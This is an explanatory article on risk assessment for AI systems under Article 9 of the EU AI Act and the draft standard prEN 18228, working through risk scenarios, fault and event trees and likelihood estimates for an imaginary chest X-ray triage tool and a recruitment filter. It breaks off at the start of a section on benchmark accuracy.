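# Risk assessment for AI systems: likelihood, severity, residual risk and post-market monitoring

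## The stages of risk assessment and the loop they form

Risk assessment for AI systems means finding out how a system could harm people, how likely and how serious that harm is, and whether the system is safe enough to supply. It is part of risk management, in which the maker also reduces the risks, tells users about those that remain, and corrects the assessment once the system is in use. Engineers developed the method for machines, medical devices and other products. Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, made it a legal duty for some AI systems.

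The duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses the system, such as a hospital or an employer. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party safety assessment. It is also high-risk if it serves one of the sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring or law enforcement. The label depends on the type of product or use, so a high-risk system may turn out to carry little risk, but its provider still has to run the process to find that out.

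### Hazard, harm and risk

An electric kettle and an imaginary AI tool show how the basic terms fit together. The tool scans chest X-rays as they arrive at a hospital and flags those a radiologist should read first.

| Term | Meaning | Kettle | Chest X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or damage to health, or an adverse effect on safety or fundamental rights | A scald | Lasting injury or death after late treatment |
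| Hazard | A potential source of harm | Boiling water | An urgent image that the tool fails to flag |
| Hazardous situation | Circumstances in which people are exposed to a hazard | A toddler can reach the dangling cord | A patient with a collapsed lung waits in the routine queue |
| Risk | The combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm | How often toddlers pull the kettle over, and how badly they burn | How often a missed flag ends in injury, and how grave the injury is |
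| Residual risk | The risk that remains after risk controls are in place | Some scalds still happen with a short cord and a locking lid | Some patients still wait too long with a time limit on unflagged images |

A risk control is any measure that removes a risk or lowers its likelihood or severity, like the short cord or the time limit. The risk depends on more than how often the tool errs, because a hazard doesn't always cause harm. Boiling water harms nobody in an empty kitchen, and a missed flag harms nobody if the radiologist happens to open that image a minute later.

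The draft European standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also builds on probability and severity. Under the draft, damage to property, data or the environment counts only where it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A fault that corrupts a hospital's image archive would count because patients depend on the archive.

### The loop

Under the CEN-CENELEC draft, the provider writes a risk management plan and sets acceptability criteria before it looks for hazards. These criteria are the rules it will later use to judge whether a residual risk is acceptable. A provider that set them after seeing the results could always choose criteria that its system meets. The provider also opens a risk management file, which collects the records from every later stage.

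Identification begins with the intended purpose, which is the use, context and conditions of use that the provider specifies. The X-ray tool's intended purpose might be to sort the reading queue for adult patients in hospitals where a radiologist eventually reads every image. The provider then adds reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that one can expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The draft's definition covers both deliberate and unintentional misuse, so it includes a junior doctor on a night shift who assumes that an unflagged image is healthy. Identification produces a list of risk scenarios, each describing a sequence of events from a hazard through a hazardous situation to a harm.

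In risk estimation, the provider assigns a likelihood and a severity to each scenario. In risk evaluation, it compares these estimates with the criteria. Estimation is a question of fact, and data can reduce the uncertainty, but evaluation also requires a judgement about what patients should have to bear. A provider that combines the two steps can easily present that judgement as a measurement. The provider records the scenarios that meet the criteria in the file, with its reasons. It sends the others to risk control with their estimates, so that the designers know whether they have to make the harm less likely or less severe.

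During risk control, the provider changes the product itself. The European Commission's *Article 9*, the consolidated legal text as of July 2026, puts safer design first, then protective measures, then information and training for deployers. The provider must also test the system before release, against metrics and thresholds set in advance, to find the most suitable measures. The provider then takes the modified system, and evidence that the measures work, into the next stage.

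A change that reduces one risk can also create another. Suppose the provider of the X-ray tool makes it flag more images. The tool misses fewer emergencies, but the urgent queue grows, and a patient with a collapsed lung may wait behind false alarms. The first list of scenarios did not include this delay, so the provider has to repeat the identification stage for the changed design.

Next the provider evaluates the remaining risk. Article 9(5) requires both the residual risk associated with each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system to be acceptable, since risks that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable together. If the system passes both tests, it can go forward to release. If it fails either and a further measure is available, the provider returns to risk control. If no measure is left, the provider must not release the system. Article 9 does not explicitly prohibit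 release in this case, but a high-risk system that fails the tests does not meet the conditions for the EU market.

A provider in that position can sometimes save the project by narrowing the intended purpose, for instance by excluding patients with earlier lung surgery. The tool then counts as a different product in the assessment, so the provider starts again from the first stage. The analysis still has to cover foreseeable misuse, because a busy hospital may well use the tool on the excluded patients.

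When the provider releases the system, it tells deployers about the residual risk in the instructions for use, which explain how to use the system and what its limits are. A hospital also needs to know the assumptions behind the risk figures. If the provider assumed that somebody reads every unflagged image within a set time, the figures hold only in hospitals that keep to that time.

Post-market monitoring, the provider's planned collection and review of experience from real use, closes the loop. It reveals hazards that were missed during identification and provides observed frequencies to replace the assumptions used in estimation. Article 9(2) describes risk management as "a continuous iterative process" that runs through the system's entire lifecycle, so a single pass before launch is unlikely to satisfy it. A software update, a new make of scanner or a hospital with a different mix of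 patients may each require another pass.

### From Guide 51 to the AI Act

This approach comes from earlier work on safety. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft safety standards, defines hazard, harm and risk much as above but leaves out fundamental rights. It also describes the cycle of assessing and reducing risk until what remains is tolerable. ISO 14971 turned this cycle into requirements for medical device manufacturers, including a duty to gather information after sale.

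Article 9(2) has the same skeleton, although the Act does not cite Guide 51. It lists four steps:

- identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks in intended use;
- estimate and evaluate the risks in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- evaluate further risks that post-market data bring to light;
- adopt measures against the risks from the first step.

The last step seems best read as requiring providers to reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use. Article 9(5) calls for the reduction of risks identified and evaluated under the whole of paragraph 2, and the CEN-CENELEC draft has providers set acceptability criteria for conditions of foreseeable misuse. The drafting is odd, though, because the last step refers back to the first, which mentions intended use only. On a literal reading, a provider would have to estimate the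 risks of misuse but not reduce them.

Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. The duty therefore covers a screen that hides how long the unflagged images have been waiting, but not a national shortage of radiologists.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote the draft standard prEN 18228 at the European Commission's request, through their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. By then JTC 21 had declined to develop two key AI Act standards jointly with ISO and IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The draft still follows the older tradition of "product-safety-focused risk management", which it names as its basis. It takes its definition of the risk management file from ISO 14971, and those of "provider",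 "deployer" and "intended purpose" from the Act. It requires providers to set objective acceptability criteria but prescribes no acceptable level of risk.

The Act and the draft extend "harm" beyond injury. If a recruitment filter rejects an applicant because of her age, she has not been injured, but the provider must assess the harm through the same stages as a scald or a late diagnosis. Medical-device engineers had no ready scale for this kind of harm, and the draft covers it in a separate annex.

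### Risk to people and risk to organisations

Many companies already practise a different kind of risk management. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations of any kind, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are the organisation's own, and the effect can be good or bad. Under this definition, a company that sells the X-ray tool would list a lawsuit, a late launch or a cheaper rival as risks, but none of these is a harm under Article 9.

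The two lists overlap when injured patients sue, but differ when the people harmed cannot see what happened to them. Suppose a recruitment filter rejects qualified applicants who never learn that software was involved. Nobody complains, the vendor's objectives are safe, and the entry sits near the bottom of the company's register, although the applicants have lost as much as they would have in a public scandal. The product-safety sense of risk centres on these affected persons, meaning people affected by a system's output even if they never operate it. The draft standard states in its scope that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations" and deals with ISO 31000 in an informative annex.

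The confusion arose because people needed a vocabulary while the European standards were missing, so they used what existed. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) bases its machine-readable terms for AI Act documentation on ISO 31000, its companion vocabulary ISO 31073, and ISO/IEC 23894, an AI standard that itself follows ISO 31000. The paper describes these standards as strong contenders for adoption under the Act, but JTC 21 has so far taken a different approach to risk management. A provider whose records use such a vocabulary will have to check that each "risk" involves harm to a person.

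The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, falls between the two senses. It is voluntary, divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and covers harm to people, organisations and ecosystems. It can help a provider organise the work, but each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk, and following the framework has no legal effect under the AI Act.

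### The unfinished standard and the legal timetable

Once the EU's Official Journal lists a European standard as harmonised, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the requirements it covers. Providers may comply by other means, but then they have to show that their system meets those requirements.

prEN 18228 has not reached that point. CEN and CENELEC sent it out for enquiry, the round in which national members comment and vote, on 7 May 2026. The Finnish body SFS (2026) took comments until 9 July. In Germany the public enquiry ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the catalogue entry of the German standards institute. The outcome does not appear to be public as of early December 2026, and DIN's project page lists two drafts and no finished standard. A mid-2026 catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, forecasts publication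 on 30 March 2027.

The draft may change little before then. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure for delayed AI standards that lets the two bodies skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leave the comments for the next version. If they use it here, the first edition will largely be the text of May 2026, with objections to it unresolved. The way these standards are developed has also drawn criticism. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU bodies, pressed the Commission for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

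The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, but the standards bodies missed both that date and an extension to August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Only EN 18286, on the provider's quality management system, has been completed. CEN-CENELEC announced this in July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), and the standard's reference was published in the Official Journal in October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A similar gap of about three months after March 2027 would put a harmonised risk management standard in mid-2027.

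European Union lawmakers postponed Article 9 and the other high-risk requirements in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, giving the late standards as one reason. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment filters, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is embedded in a regulated product or is itself such a product. The X-ray tool would fall under the later date if medical-device law requires a third-party assessment of it, though its maker has duties under that law in the meantime. The monitoring and incident-reporting duties of Articles 72 and 73 kept the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. But these duties cover high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems don't apply until the later dates, so the duties have little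 practical effect before then.

Two provisions of the European Union regulation ease the deadlines further. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling new units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. For AI in regulated products, the Commission must also specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act, and in those areas it may limit particular requirements, including Article 9. The maker of an X-ray tool could therefore have to do little risk management in 2028 beyond what medical-device law already required.

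## Risk scenarios: tracing a path from hazard to harm

Developers usually know how often their system errs, but its risk also depends on the circumstances of each error. Suppose the X-ray tool misses a collapsed lung in two patients. Doctors found the first patient's collapse yesterday and put in a drain, and today's image only checks that the drain works. The second patient came in with mild chest pain, and nobody suspects a collapsed lung. The error endangers only the second patient, because the first patient's doctors already know about the collapse.

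For this reason the unit of assessment is the risk scenario, which covers the whole path from hazard to harm. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, built a formal definition of risk on scenarios. Their analyst asks what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Each scenario s then has a probability p and a consequence x, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

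R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

The analyst has to define the scenario before estimating its likelihood, because a probability of 1 in 1,000 is meaningless without a description of what would happen and in which circumstances.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says that a usable scenario should specify the initiating hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order, the barriers that may succeed or fail, and the final harm. The paper criticizes the habit of presenting an advanced model's capability scores as a measure of its risk. A score is only an input to the risk assessment, since it leaves out who uses the capability, against whom and by what route. The X-ray tool's miss rate is also only an input.

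### Two scenarios for the X-ray tool

The imaginary tool checks images for one condition, a collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space around the lung and presses on it. Before the hospital bought the tool, radiologists read images in order of arrival. Now they read the flagged ones first. This delays the unflagged images, so a patient whose collapsed lung the tool misses may wait longer than she would have without it.

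Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated this effect in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, using data from a Hamburg university hospital. Their software ranked about a million simulated X-rays by eight findings, with a collapsed lung as the most urgent. When radiologists read X-rays in order of arrival, patients with a collapsed lung waited 80 minutes for a report on average and 890 minutes at worst. With the software, the average fell to 36 minutes, but the longest wait rose to 1,178 minutes, nearly 20 hours. A perfect classifier would have cut the longest wait to 320 minutes, so the increase was due to cases the software missed.

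The researchers then made the software more sensitive. The share of collapsed lungs it missed fell from 18% to 5%, but the longest wait rose from 1,178 to 1,293 minutes. Each maximum is a single case, so the rise may be chance. However, the more sensitive setting also raised many more false alarms, which go ahead of any case the software still misses. A provider that looked only at the miss rate would have counted the change as a clear improvement. The simulation stops at waiting times, so it covers the middle of the scenario but not the step from delay to injury.

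This delay is one of two scenarios for the tool. The other is the night-shift doctor's misuse, taking "no flag" to mean "healthy".

| | Delay scenario | Reassurance scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The tool fails to flag a collapsed lung | The tool leaves an image unflagged, rightly or wrongly |
| Conditions | Many other images are waiting | A doctor can see the flags before a radiologist has read the image |
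| Events | Flagged images overtake this one, and the collapse worsens | The doctor takes the missing flag for a clean result and sends the patient home |
| Barrier that may fail | Ward staff notice that the patient is struggling to breathe | A radiologist reads the image later and the hospital calls the patient back |
| Harm | Lasting injury or death after late treatment | Injury or death from an untreated condition |

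In the reassurance scenario, the tool may have made no error. If the patient has pneumonia, the tool was right not to flag a collapsed lung, but she still goes home untreated. An analyst who started from a list of model errors would miss this scenario.

The provider has to consider only scenarios that fall within the system's intended purpose or its reasonably foreseeable misuse. The CEN-CENELEC draft defines intended purpose to include promotional and sales statements as well as the instructions for use. If the provider advertises that the tool can clear normal images overnight, then sending patients home on a missing flag is arguably part of the intended purpose, whatever the instructions say. The draft's notes on misuse cover the behaviour of all types of relevant users, so the provider can't assume that only trained radiologists will look at the flags. Misuse may also come from another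 system, such as bed-planning software that treats a missing flag as a sign that the patient can leave. Deciding what is reasonably foreseeable takes judgement. Over-trust in a missing flag is easy to foresee, but it is less clear whether the provider should foresee a clinic feeding photographs of old X-ray films into the tool.

### Working back from a harm: the fault tree

In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with a harm, the "top event", and repeatedly asks what could have caused it. American aerospace and missile engineers developed the method in the early 1960s. Before drawing the tree, the analyst has to decide where the system ends. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US nuclear regulator, calls this choice vital because the outer boundary determines how comprehensive the analysis is. If the provider draws the boundary around the software,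 late treatment never appears in the tree, so the boundary has to include the reading queue and the ward.

At each step the analyst looks for the immediate causes and joins them with a gate. An AND gate means that all the causes must occur, and an OR gate means that one is enough. The branches end at basic events, which the analyst doesn't break down further. For the delay scenario a small tree looks like this:

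- **Top event:** a collapsed lung causes lasting injury because treatment came too late. All four of these must hold (AND):
  - The image sits unflagged in the queue, because either (OR)
    - the tool misses the collapse, or
    - a transfer fault keeps the image from reaching the tool.
  - The queue is long.
  - Ward staff don't recognise the collapse themselves, because either (OR)
    - the patient shows no clear signs, or
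    - they take the missing flag to mean that the lung is healthy.
  - The collapse worsens during the wait.

The analyst then looks for the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to produce the top event. There are four here, because either of two causes can leave the image unflagged and either of two can leave the ward unaware. One consists of a missed collapse, a long queue, a patient without clear signs and a worsening collapse. If any one of these events does not occur, this combination cannot lead to injury.

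The four sets show designers how much each fix would cover. Better image recognition acts on only two of them, because the other two begin with a transfer fault. The long queue is part of all four, so a rule that moves any image to the front after a fixed wait acts on every set. When Baltruschat and colleagues added such a rule to their simulation, the longest wait for a collapsed lung fell from 1,178 to 979 minutes, and the average rose by only three minutes. The probabilities in the tree can't simply be multiplied, because the events are not independent. For example, a single missed flag both leaves the image in the slow queue and reassures the staff.

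Each event in the tree is ordinary on its own. Radiology departments have long queues, and software misses things. In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, written for NASA, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) warn that several likely and almost harmless events can combine to cause a severe accident, and that such combinations often threaten safety more than rare single disasters do. NASA had given up numerical risk analysis because an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave such a low probability of success, and it returned to the method only after the Challenger accident in 1986.

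### Working forward from a first event: the event tree

An event tree runs in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with an initiating event, such as the tool failing to flag a collapsed lung, and asks, in chronological order, whether each thing that could prevent harm succeeds or fails.

| Is the queue short? | Do ward staff notice signs? | Is the patient stable until the reading? | Outcome |
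|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | – | Treatment on time |
| No | Yes | – | A doctor asks for an urgent reading, with a short delay |
| No | No | Yes | Late treatment without lasting injury |
| No | No | No | Lasting injury or death |

The same error leads to four outcomes, and only the last is the top event of the fault tree. The event tree omits the transfer fault because it begins with an error by the tool. The fault tree omits the third outcome, a near miss, which the provider should know about because it is a warning. Analysts therefore use the two together. As Touzet and colleagues describe, an event tree gives the sequence and a fault tree shows why each safeguard in it might fail. A bow-tie diagram combines both, with causes to the left of a central event and consequences to the right.

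Both trees work best when harm follows from a failure. For harm that arises from interactions between working parts, Touzet and colleagues recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which the analyst models the system as control loops and looks for actions that are unsafe in their context. In the hospital, the analyst might notice that flags influence the ward's decisions but nobody tells staff what a missing flag means. The reassurance scenario follows from that gap, even though the software, the screen and the doctor have all done what their designers or employers expected.

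### Exposure, vulnerability and response

*AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme borrowed from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which treats the risk of a disaster as the product of a hazard, the people and things exposed to it, and their vulnerability. Later climate research added the response, meaning the measures that already reduce the risk. For the X-ray tool, the hazard is a missed collapse, and the exposed people are the patients whose images pass through the queue. Some are more vulnerable because they have weak lungs, or because they are sedated and can't complain of breathlessness. A fault tree has no natural place for such facts about patients. The response includes the ward's regular checks on breathing.

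Each of these four determinants has drivers, the individual factors that raise or lower its contribution to the risk. Drivers can add up, compound (produce an effect together), or cascade (one sets off the next). Novelli and colleagues illustrate this with software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Poor training data may lead it to overestimate the risk for some ethnic groups. If the software is also opaque, nobody notices the bias, and the two drivers compound into lasting discrimination. The same data carry less risk when people can inspect how the software reaches its predictions, because they can find the bias. Judges who don't understand the statistics add a vulnerability, while a rule against using postcodes is part of the response.

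The scheme still ends in ratings of likelihood and severity. Hazard and response determine the likelihood, and hazard, exposure and vulnerability determine the severity. But the scheme keeps the reasons for both ratings visible. Two hospitals might arrive at the same ratings, one because it has too few night staff and the other because most of its patients are in intensive care, and they would need different measures. The scheme also counts "ancillary" risks, which come from the regulation itself. A ban on X-ray triage, for example, would create a risk of slower diagnosis. In a test described in *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*, one commercial tool cut the average time to diagnose a collapsed lung from 69 minutes to 8. The scheme has no rule for turning a list of drivers into a rating, so two careful analysts could agree on every driver and still disagree on the rating.

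Novelli and colleagues add a proportionality test, which they take from the legal theorist Robert Alexy. They wrote while the Act was still a draft, and the test asks whether the legal category of a system (prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk or minimal-risk) suits a given scenario. A category must promote at least one legal value, and no equally effective category may do less damage to the others. The remaining trade-off goes into a formula:

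weight = (I × A) / (C × B)

Here, I is how strongly the category's restrictions interfere with the value the system serves, such as public safety, and C is how important it is in this scenario to protect a competing value, such as privacy. A and B are the general weights of the two values. I is 16 for a ban, 4 for the high-risk category, 2 for limited risk and 1 for minimal risk. Under this method, a result between 1 and 4 is considered proportionate, and any other result is a reason to reconsider the category.

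Their worked example shows a weakness in the test, which would approve both a ban on the reoffending software and its regulated use in court. They set I at 16 and the other three values at 4, which gives a weight of 4, and they conclude that the high-risk category is appropriate. But on their own scale, 16 is the interference value for a ban, and the high-risk value is 4. Using 4 gives a weight of 1, which is also within the accepted range. A provider working under Article 9 will probably get more from the four determinants than from the formula, since the law has already fixed its system's category.

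### Harm without an accident

A recruitment system that disadvantages a group is hard to describe as a risk scenario, because nothing visibly goes wrong at any one moment. Suppose a system scores 1,000 equally qualified applicants and forwards everyone above a fixed score. It forwards 240 of the 800 applicants educated domestically (30%) and 40 of the 200 educated abroad (20%). At the 30% rate, it would have forwarded 60 of those educated abroad, so about twenty people lost their chance of an interview. Nobody can tell which twenty, and each rejection looks reasonable by itself.

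The provider can still write a scenario if its last step is a difference in rates between groups. The hazard might be that the system favours phrasing that applicants learn at local schools. The hazardous situation arises when recruiters read only the applications the system forwards, and the harm is a lower chance of an interview for equally good applicants who studied elsewhere. A fault tree also works if its top event is a gap in selection rates above a limit the provider set in advance.

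*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), a checklist developed with a bank's software and compliance teams, suggests comparing the system's outputs across demographic and linguistic groups and running simulated applicant profiles through it. A gap between real groups may reflect real differences in experience, but if two simulated applicants differ only in where they went to school, experience cannot explain a difference in their scores. How serious such a harm is remains a separate question for the severity rating.

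### Models whose uses nobody can list

A recruitment system has a clear purpose, even though its harm is diffuse, but a general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, has no single purpose. It may help someone draft a will, write malware or summarise a patient's record, and its developer can't trace a path through every use. Novelli and colleagues consider scenarios the only way to regulate such models in detail, because nobody can say in advance which values an open-ended model will affect. But each scenario has to specify a use, so their proposal still leaves the developer with more uses than it can trace.

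Developers can get further by starting from the harm, because there are far fewer ways to cause a catastrophe than there are uses for a model. An analyst can ask what a model would have to contribute to each of those ways. Touzet and colleagues sketch an event tree that begins when a developer releases a model capable of sophisticated phishing without sufficient safeguards. The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack, and whether the attack reaches critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from a minor disruption to a widespread power failure. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for signatories to model systemic risks, which are mostly on this scale. Published scenarios, though, tend to cover a single field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and few follow the whole chain from hazard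 to harm.

This approach leaves out ordinary harms, such as a bad tenancy agreement. Some of these reappear when a company builds the model into a product with its own intended purpose. If the product is high-risk, that company is its provider and has to write the scenarios, but it may not know enough about the model to do so. Punzi and colleagues point out that the Act entitles the company to only part of the technical documentation that the model's developer must keep for the authorities. In a recruitment product, the fault tree would then stop at a basic event such as "the model scores the applicant too low", with no causes underneath. The company can test how often this happens and try to obtain more information by contract.

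### The scenarios nobody listed

Critics of scenario analysis have long argued that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase a critic of a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety who worried about the scenarios its analysts hadn't thought of, rather than those in the study, and so would never be satisfied, however thorough the work.

Kaplan and Garrick answer that the objection applies equally to every alternative. A hospital that rejects the X-ray tool keeps its old queue, which also has unlisted dangers. They also add an "other" entry to the list and estimate its probability from experience, as with the rest. If a system has run 30,000 times without an unlisted harm, a rate above 1 in 10,000 is hard to believe, since at that rate the chance of a clean record would be only about 5%.

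This answer is sound for a reactor with decades of operation behind it, but much weaker for AI systems. A new product has no record, an update may make the old record irrelevant, and a clean record is weak evidence of safety if nobody would have noticed the harm. An "other" entry also gives designers nothing to work on, because it contains no path they could block.

In his keynote address *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences* (2018), Garrick called incompleteness the criticism of risk assessment that stands out above all others, even in nuclear power. He thought much of it was a choice. Analysts knew how to do fuller studies but didn't because regulations didn't require them. He traced the loss of cooling at one Fukushima reactor in 2011 to a failure to understand how its safety valves would behave under degraded conditions, which engineers could have studied beforehand.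 On this view, a provider should worry less about scenarios it couldn't have imagined than about those it could have found with a little more work.

Structured hazard taxonomies help analysts find hazards they would otherwise miss. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, argued that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. With a checklist of hazard types, a provider can see, for example, that it has never considered interactions with other software. The CEN-CENELEC draft includes an annex of example hazards that could serve as a starting point. However, a taxonomy contains only the types that somebody has already recognised, and a team that treats it as exhaustive may stop looking for hazards too early.

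Incident databases, which collect reports of harm from AI systems in use, add risk scenarios that analysts failed to predict. However, they over-represent visible harm. A wrongful arrest gets into the news, but job applicants wrongly denied an interview by an AI system often don't know there is anything to report.

Monitoring can pick up some of what remains, because a provider may notice an effect without having foreseen its cause. In Punzi and colleagues' approach, providers decide which patterns in a system's output count as warning signs, such as an unexpected shift in how it ranks applicants. Providers have to plan the data collection before release, since they can find patterns only in data that somebody collects. If the maker of the X-ray tool receives the tool's flags but not the radiologists' findings, it won't learn which collapsed lungs the tool missed.

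## Likelihood: estimating the probability of harm

Once a provider has written its risk scenarios, it has to estimate how often each would end in harm. The system's error rate is only one of the things this likelihood depends on, though the two are easy to confuse.

In ISO 14971, the medical-device standard, the likelihood of harm is P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises and P2 is the probability that this situation leads to harm.

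Suppose a hospital sends 100,000 chest images a year through the X-ray tool, and 1% of them, or 1,000, show a collapsed lung. The tool flags 95% of these and misses the other 50, so those patients wait in the routine queue. P1 is 50 in 100,000, or 0.0005 per image. If the longer wait adds a 4% chance of serious harm, the likelihood is 0.0005 × 0.04 = 0.00002 per image, or 2 serious harms a year.

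| Quantity | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Missed collapsed lungs with all collapsed lungs | 5% |
| P1 | Missed collapsed lungs with all images | 0.0005 |
| P2 | Serious harms with missed collapsed lungs | 0.04 |
| Likelihood of harm | Serious harms with all images | 0.00002 |

Two harms a year is 1 in 50,000 images, or 1 in 500 images that show a collapsed lung. Both figures are correct, and a provider that quotes one without saying which images it covers can make the same tool look very safe or rather dangerous. Two a year is also an average. If the harms occur independently, about one year in seven will pass without any, so a hospital learns little from a first year without harm.

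The error rate matters even less in the reassurance scenario, where a doctor treats the absence of a flag as a clean result. Here P1 is the probability that a doctor sends an ill patient home because the tool did not flag the image. Even a tool that recognised every collapsed lung would leave P1 above zero, because it does not check for other illnesses.

Analysts have some freedom to choose where to divide the path. One analyst might say that the hazardous situation begins as soon as the tool misses a collapsed lung, and another that it begins only if the queue is also long. If the queue is long half the time, and a short queue never leads to harm, the second analyst gets a P1 of 0.00025 and a P2 of 8%. The product is still 0.00002, but multiplying one analyst's P1 by the other's P2 would give a result that is wrong by a factor of two.

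Splitting the probability of harm into P1 and P2 has a practical use for an AI system, because different people hold the evidence. The provider can measure misses by running the tool on old images, but only doctors who follow up their patients know what a delay does to them. The split comes from Annex C of ISO 14971, "Fundamental risk concepts". The edition from AAMI (2019), the US association for medical instrumentation, lists this annex as informative, so it creates no requirements. Some practitioners think the split isn't worth the trouble. In *Probability of Occurrence* (Bills and O'Leary, 2023), an exchange on a forum for regulatory professionals, O'Leary advises manufacturers never to use P1 and P2, because the concept is "pedagogical and not practical".

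### Changing the inputs

The provider can check how much each input matters by doubling it and leaving the others alone.

| Change | P1 | P2 | Likelihood per image | Harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0005 | 0.04 | 0.00002 | 2 |
| 200,000 images a year | 0.0005 | 0.04 | 0.00002 | 4 |
| 2% of images show a collapsed lung | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.00004 | 4 |
| The tool misses 10% of collapsed lungs | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.00004 | 4 |
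| The longer wait adds an 8% chance of harm | 0.0005 | 0.08 | 0.00004 | 4 |

Each change doubles the number of harms, and all four together would raise it to 32. If the share flagged falls from 95% to 90%, the share missed rises from 5% to 10%, which doubles the harms. The share of images that show a collapsed lung depends on the hospital, not the software. In a chest unit where that share is 5%, the same tool would cause 10 harms per 100,000 images.

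The inputs count equally in the calculation, but the provider knows some more accurately than others. Hospitals count their images exactly, while the 4% may be little more than a guess. If the true value could be from 1% to 10%, the tool could cause 0.5 to 5 harms a year, and the provider would learn more from a study of delayed treatment than from another round of image tests.

In practice the inputs also tend to change together. If the number of images doubles and the hospital hires no more radiologists, the queue gets longer and the chance that a missed flag causes harm rises. If that chance also doubles, the estimate is 8 harms a year, which a provider would not find by varying one input at a time.

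### What testing can prove

Suppose the provider watches n independent uses of the tool and sees no harm. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is nearly −3. After 3,000 uses without harm, the provider can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. To show that the rate is below 0.00002, the provider needs 3/0.00002 = 150,000 harm-free uses, which is a year and a half of the hospital's images.

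Most tools that are good enough would fail this test. A tool with a true rate of exactly 0.00002 causes three harms on average in 150,000 uses, and has only a 5% chance of causing none. To have an 80% chance of causing none, a tool would need a true rate about thirteen times lower. If a single harm occurs, the number of uses needed rises from 150,000 to about 237,000.

The formula also assumes that the uses are independent, but 150,000 images from a few hospitals are not, because they share scanners and night shifts and the software repeats its mistakes. If whether a delay injures anyone depends mostly on how a hospital staffs its wards, a trial in ten hospitals tests only ten staffing arrangements, however many images it includes. Finding no harm in those ten hospitals can't rule out that one hospital in four has a dangerous arrangement. A use also counts as harm-free only if somebody followed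 up the patient and checked for harm.

Other industries set limits too strict to verify with this kind of test. In the United States, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. To verify this limit by testing, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without such a failure under the 3/n rule, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Aircraft makers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts and how those parts back each other up.

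The provider of the X-ray tool can also estimate each part of the probability separately. If it runs the tool on 1,000 archived images of collapsed lungs and the tool misses 50, the true miss rate probably lies between 3.8% and 6.5%. This test uses 1,000 old images instead of 150,000 live patients, and it harms nobody. But it cannot measure how a delay would have affected the patients, so the provider still needs another source for P2.

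### Why benchmark accuracy is a poor stand-in

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and developers of general-purpose models usually publish the share that their model gets right. A score of 97% means that the model got 3% of those tasks wrong, but its error rate in use may differ.

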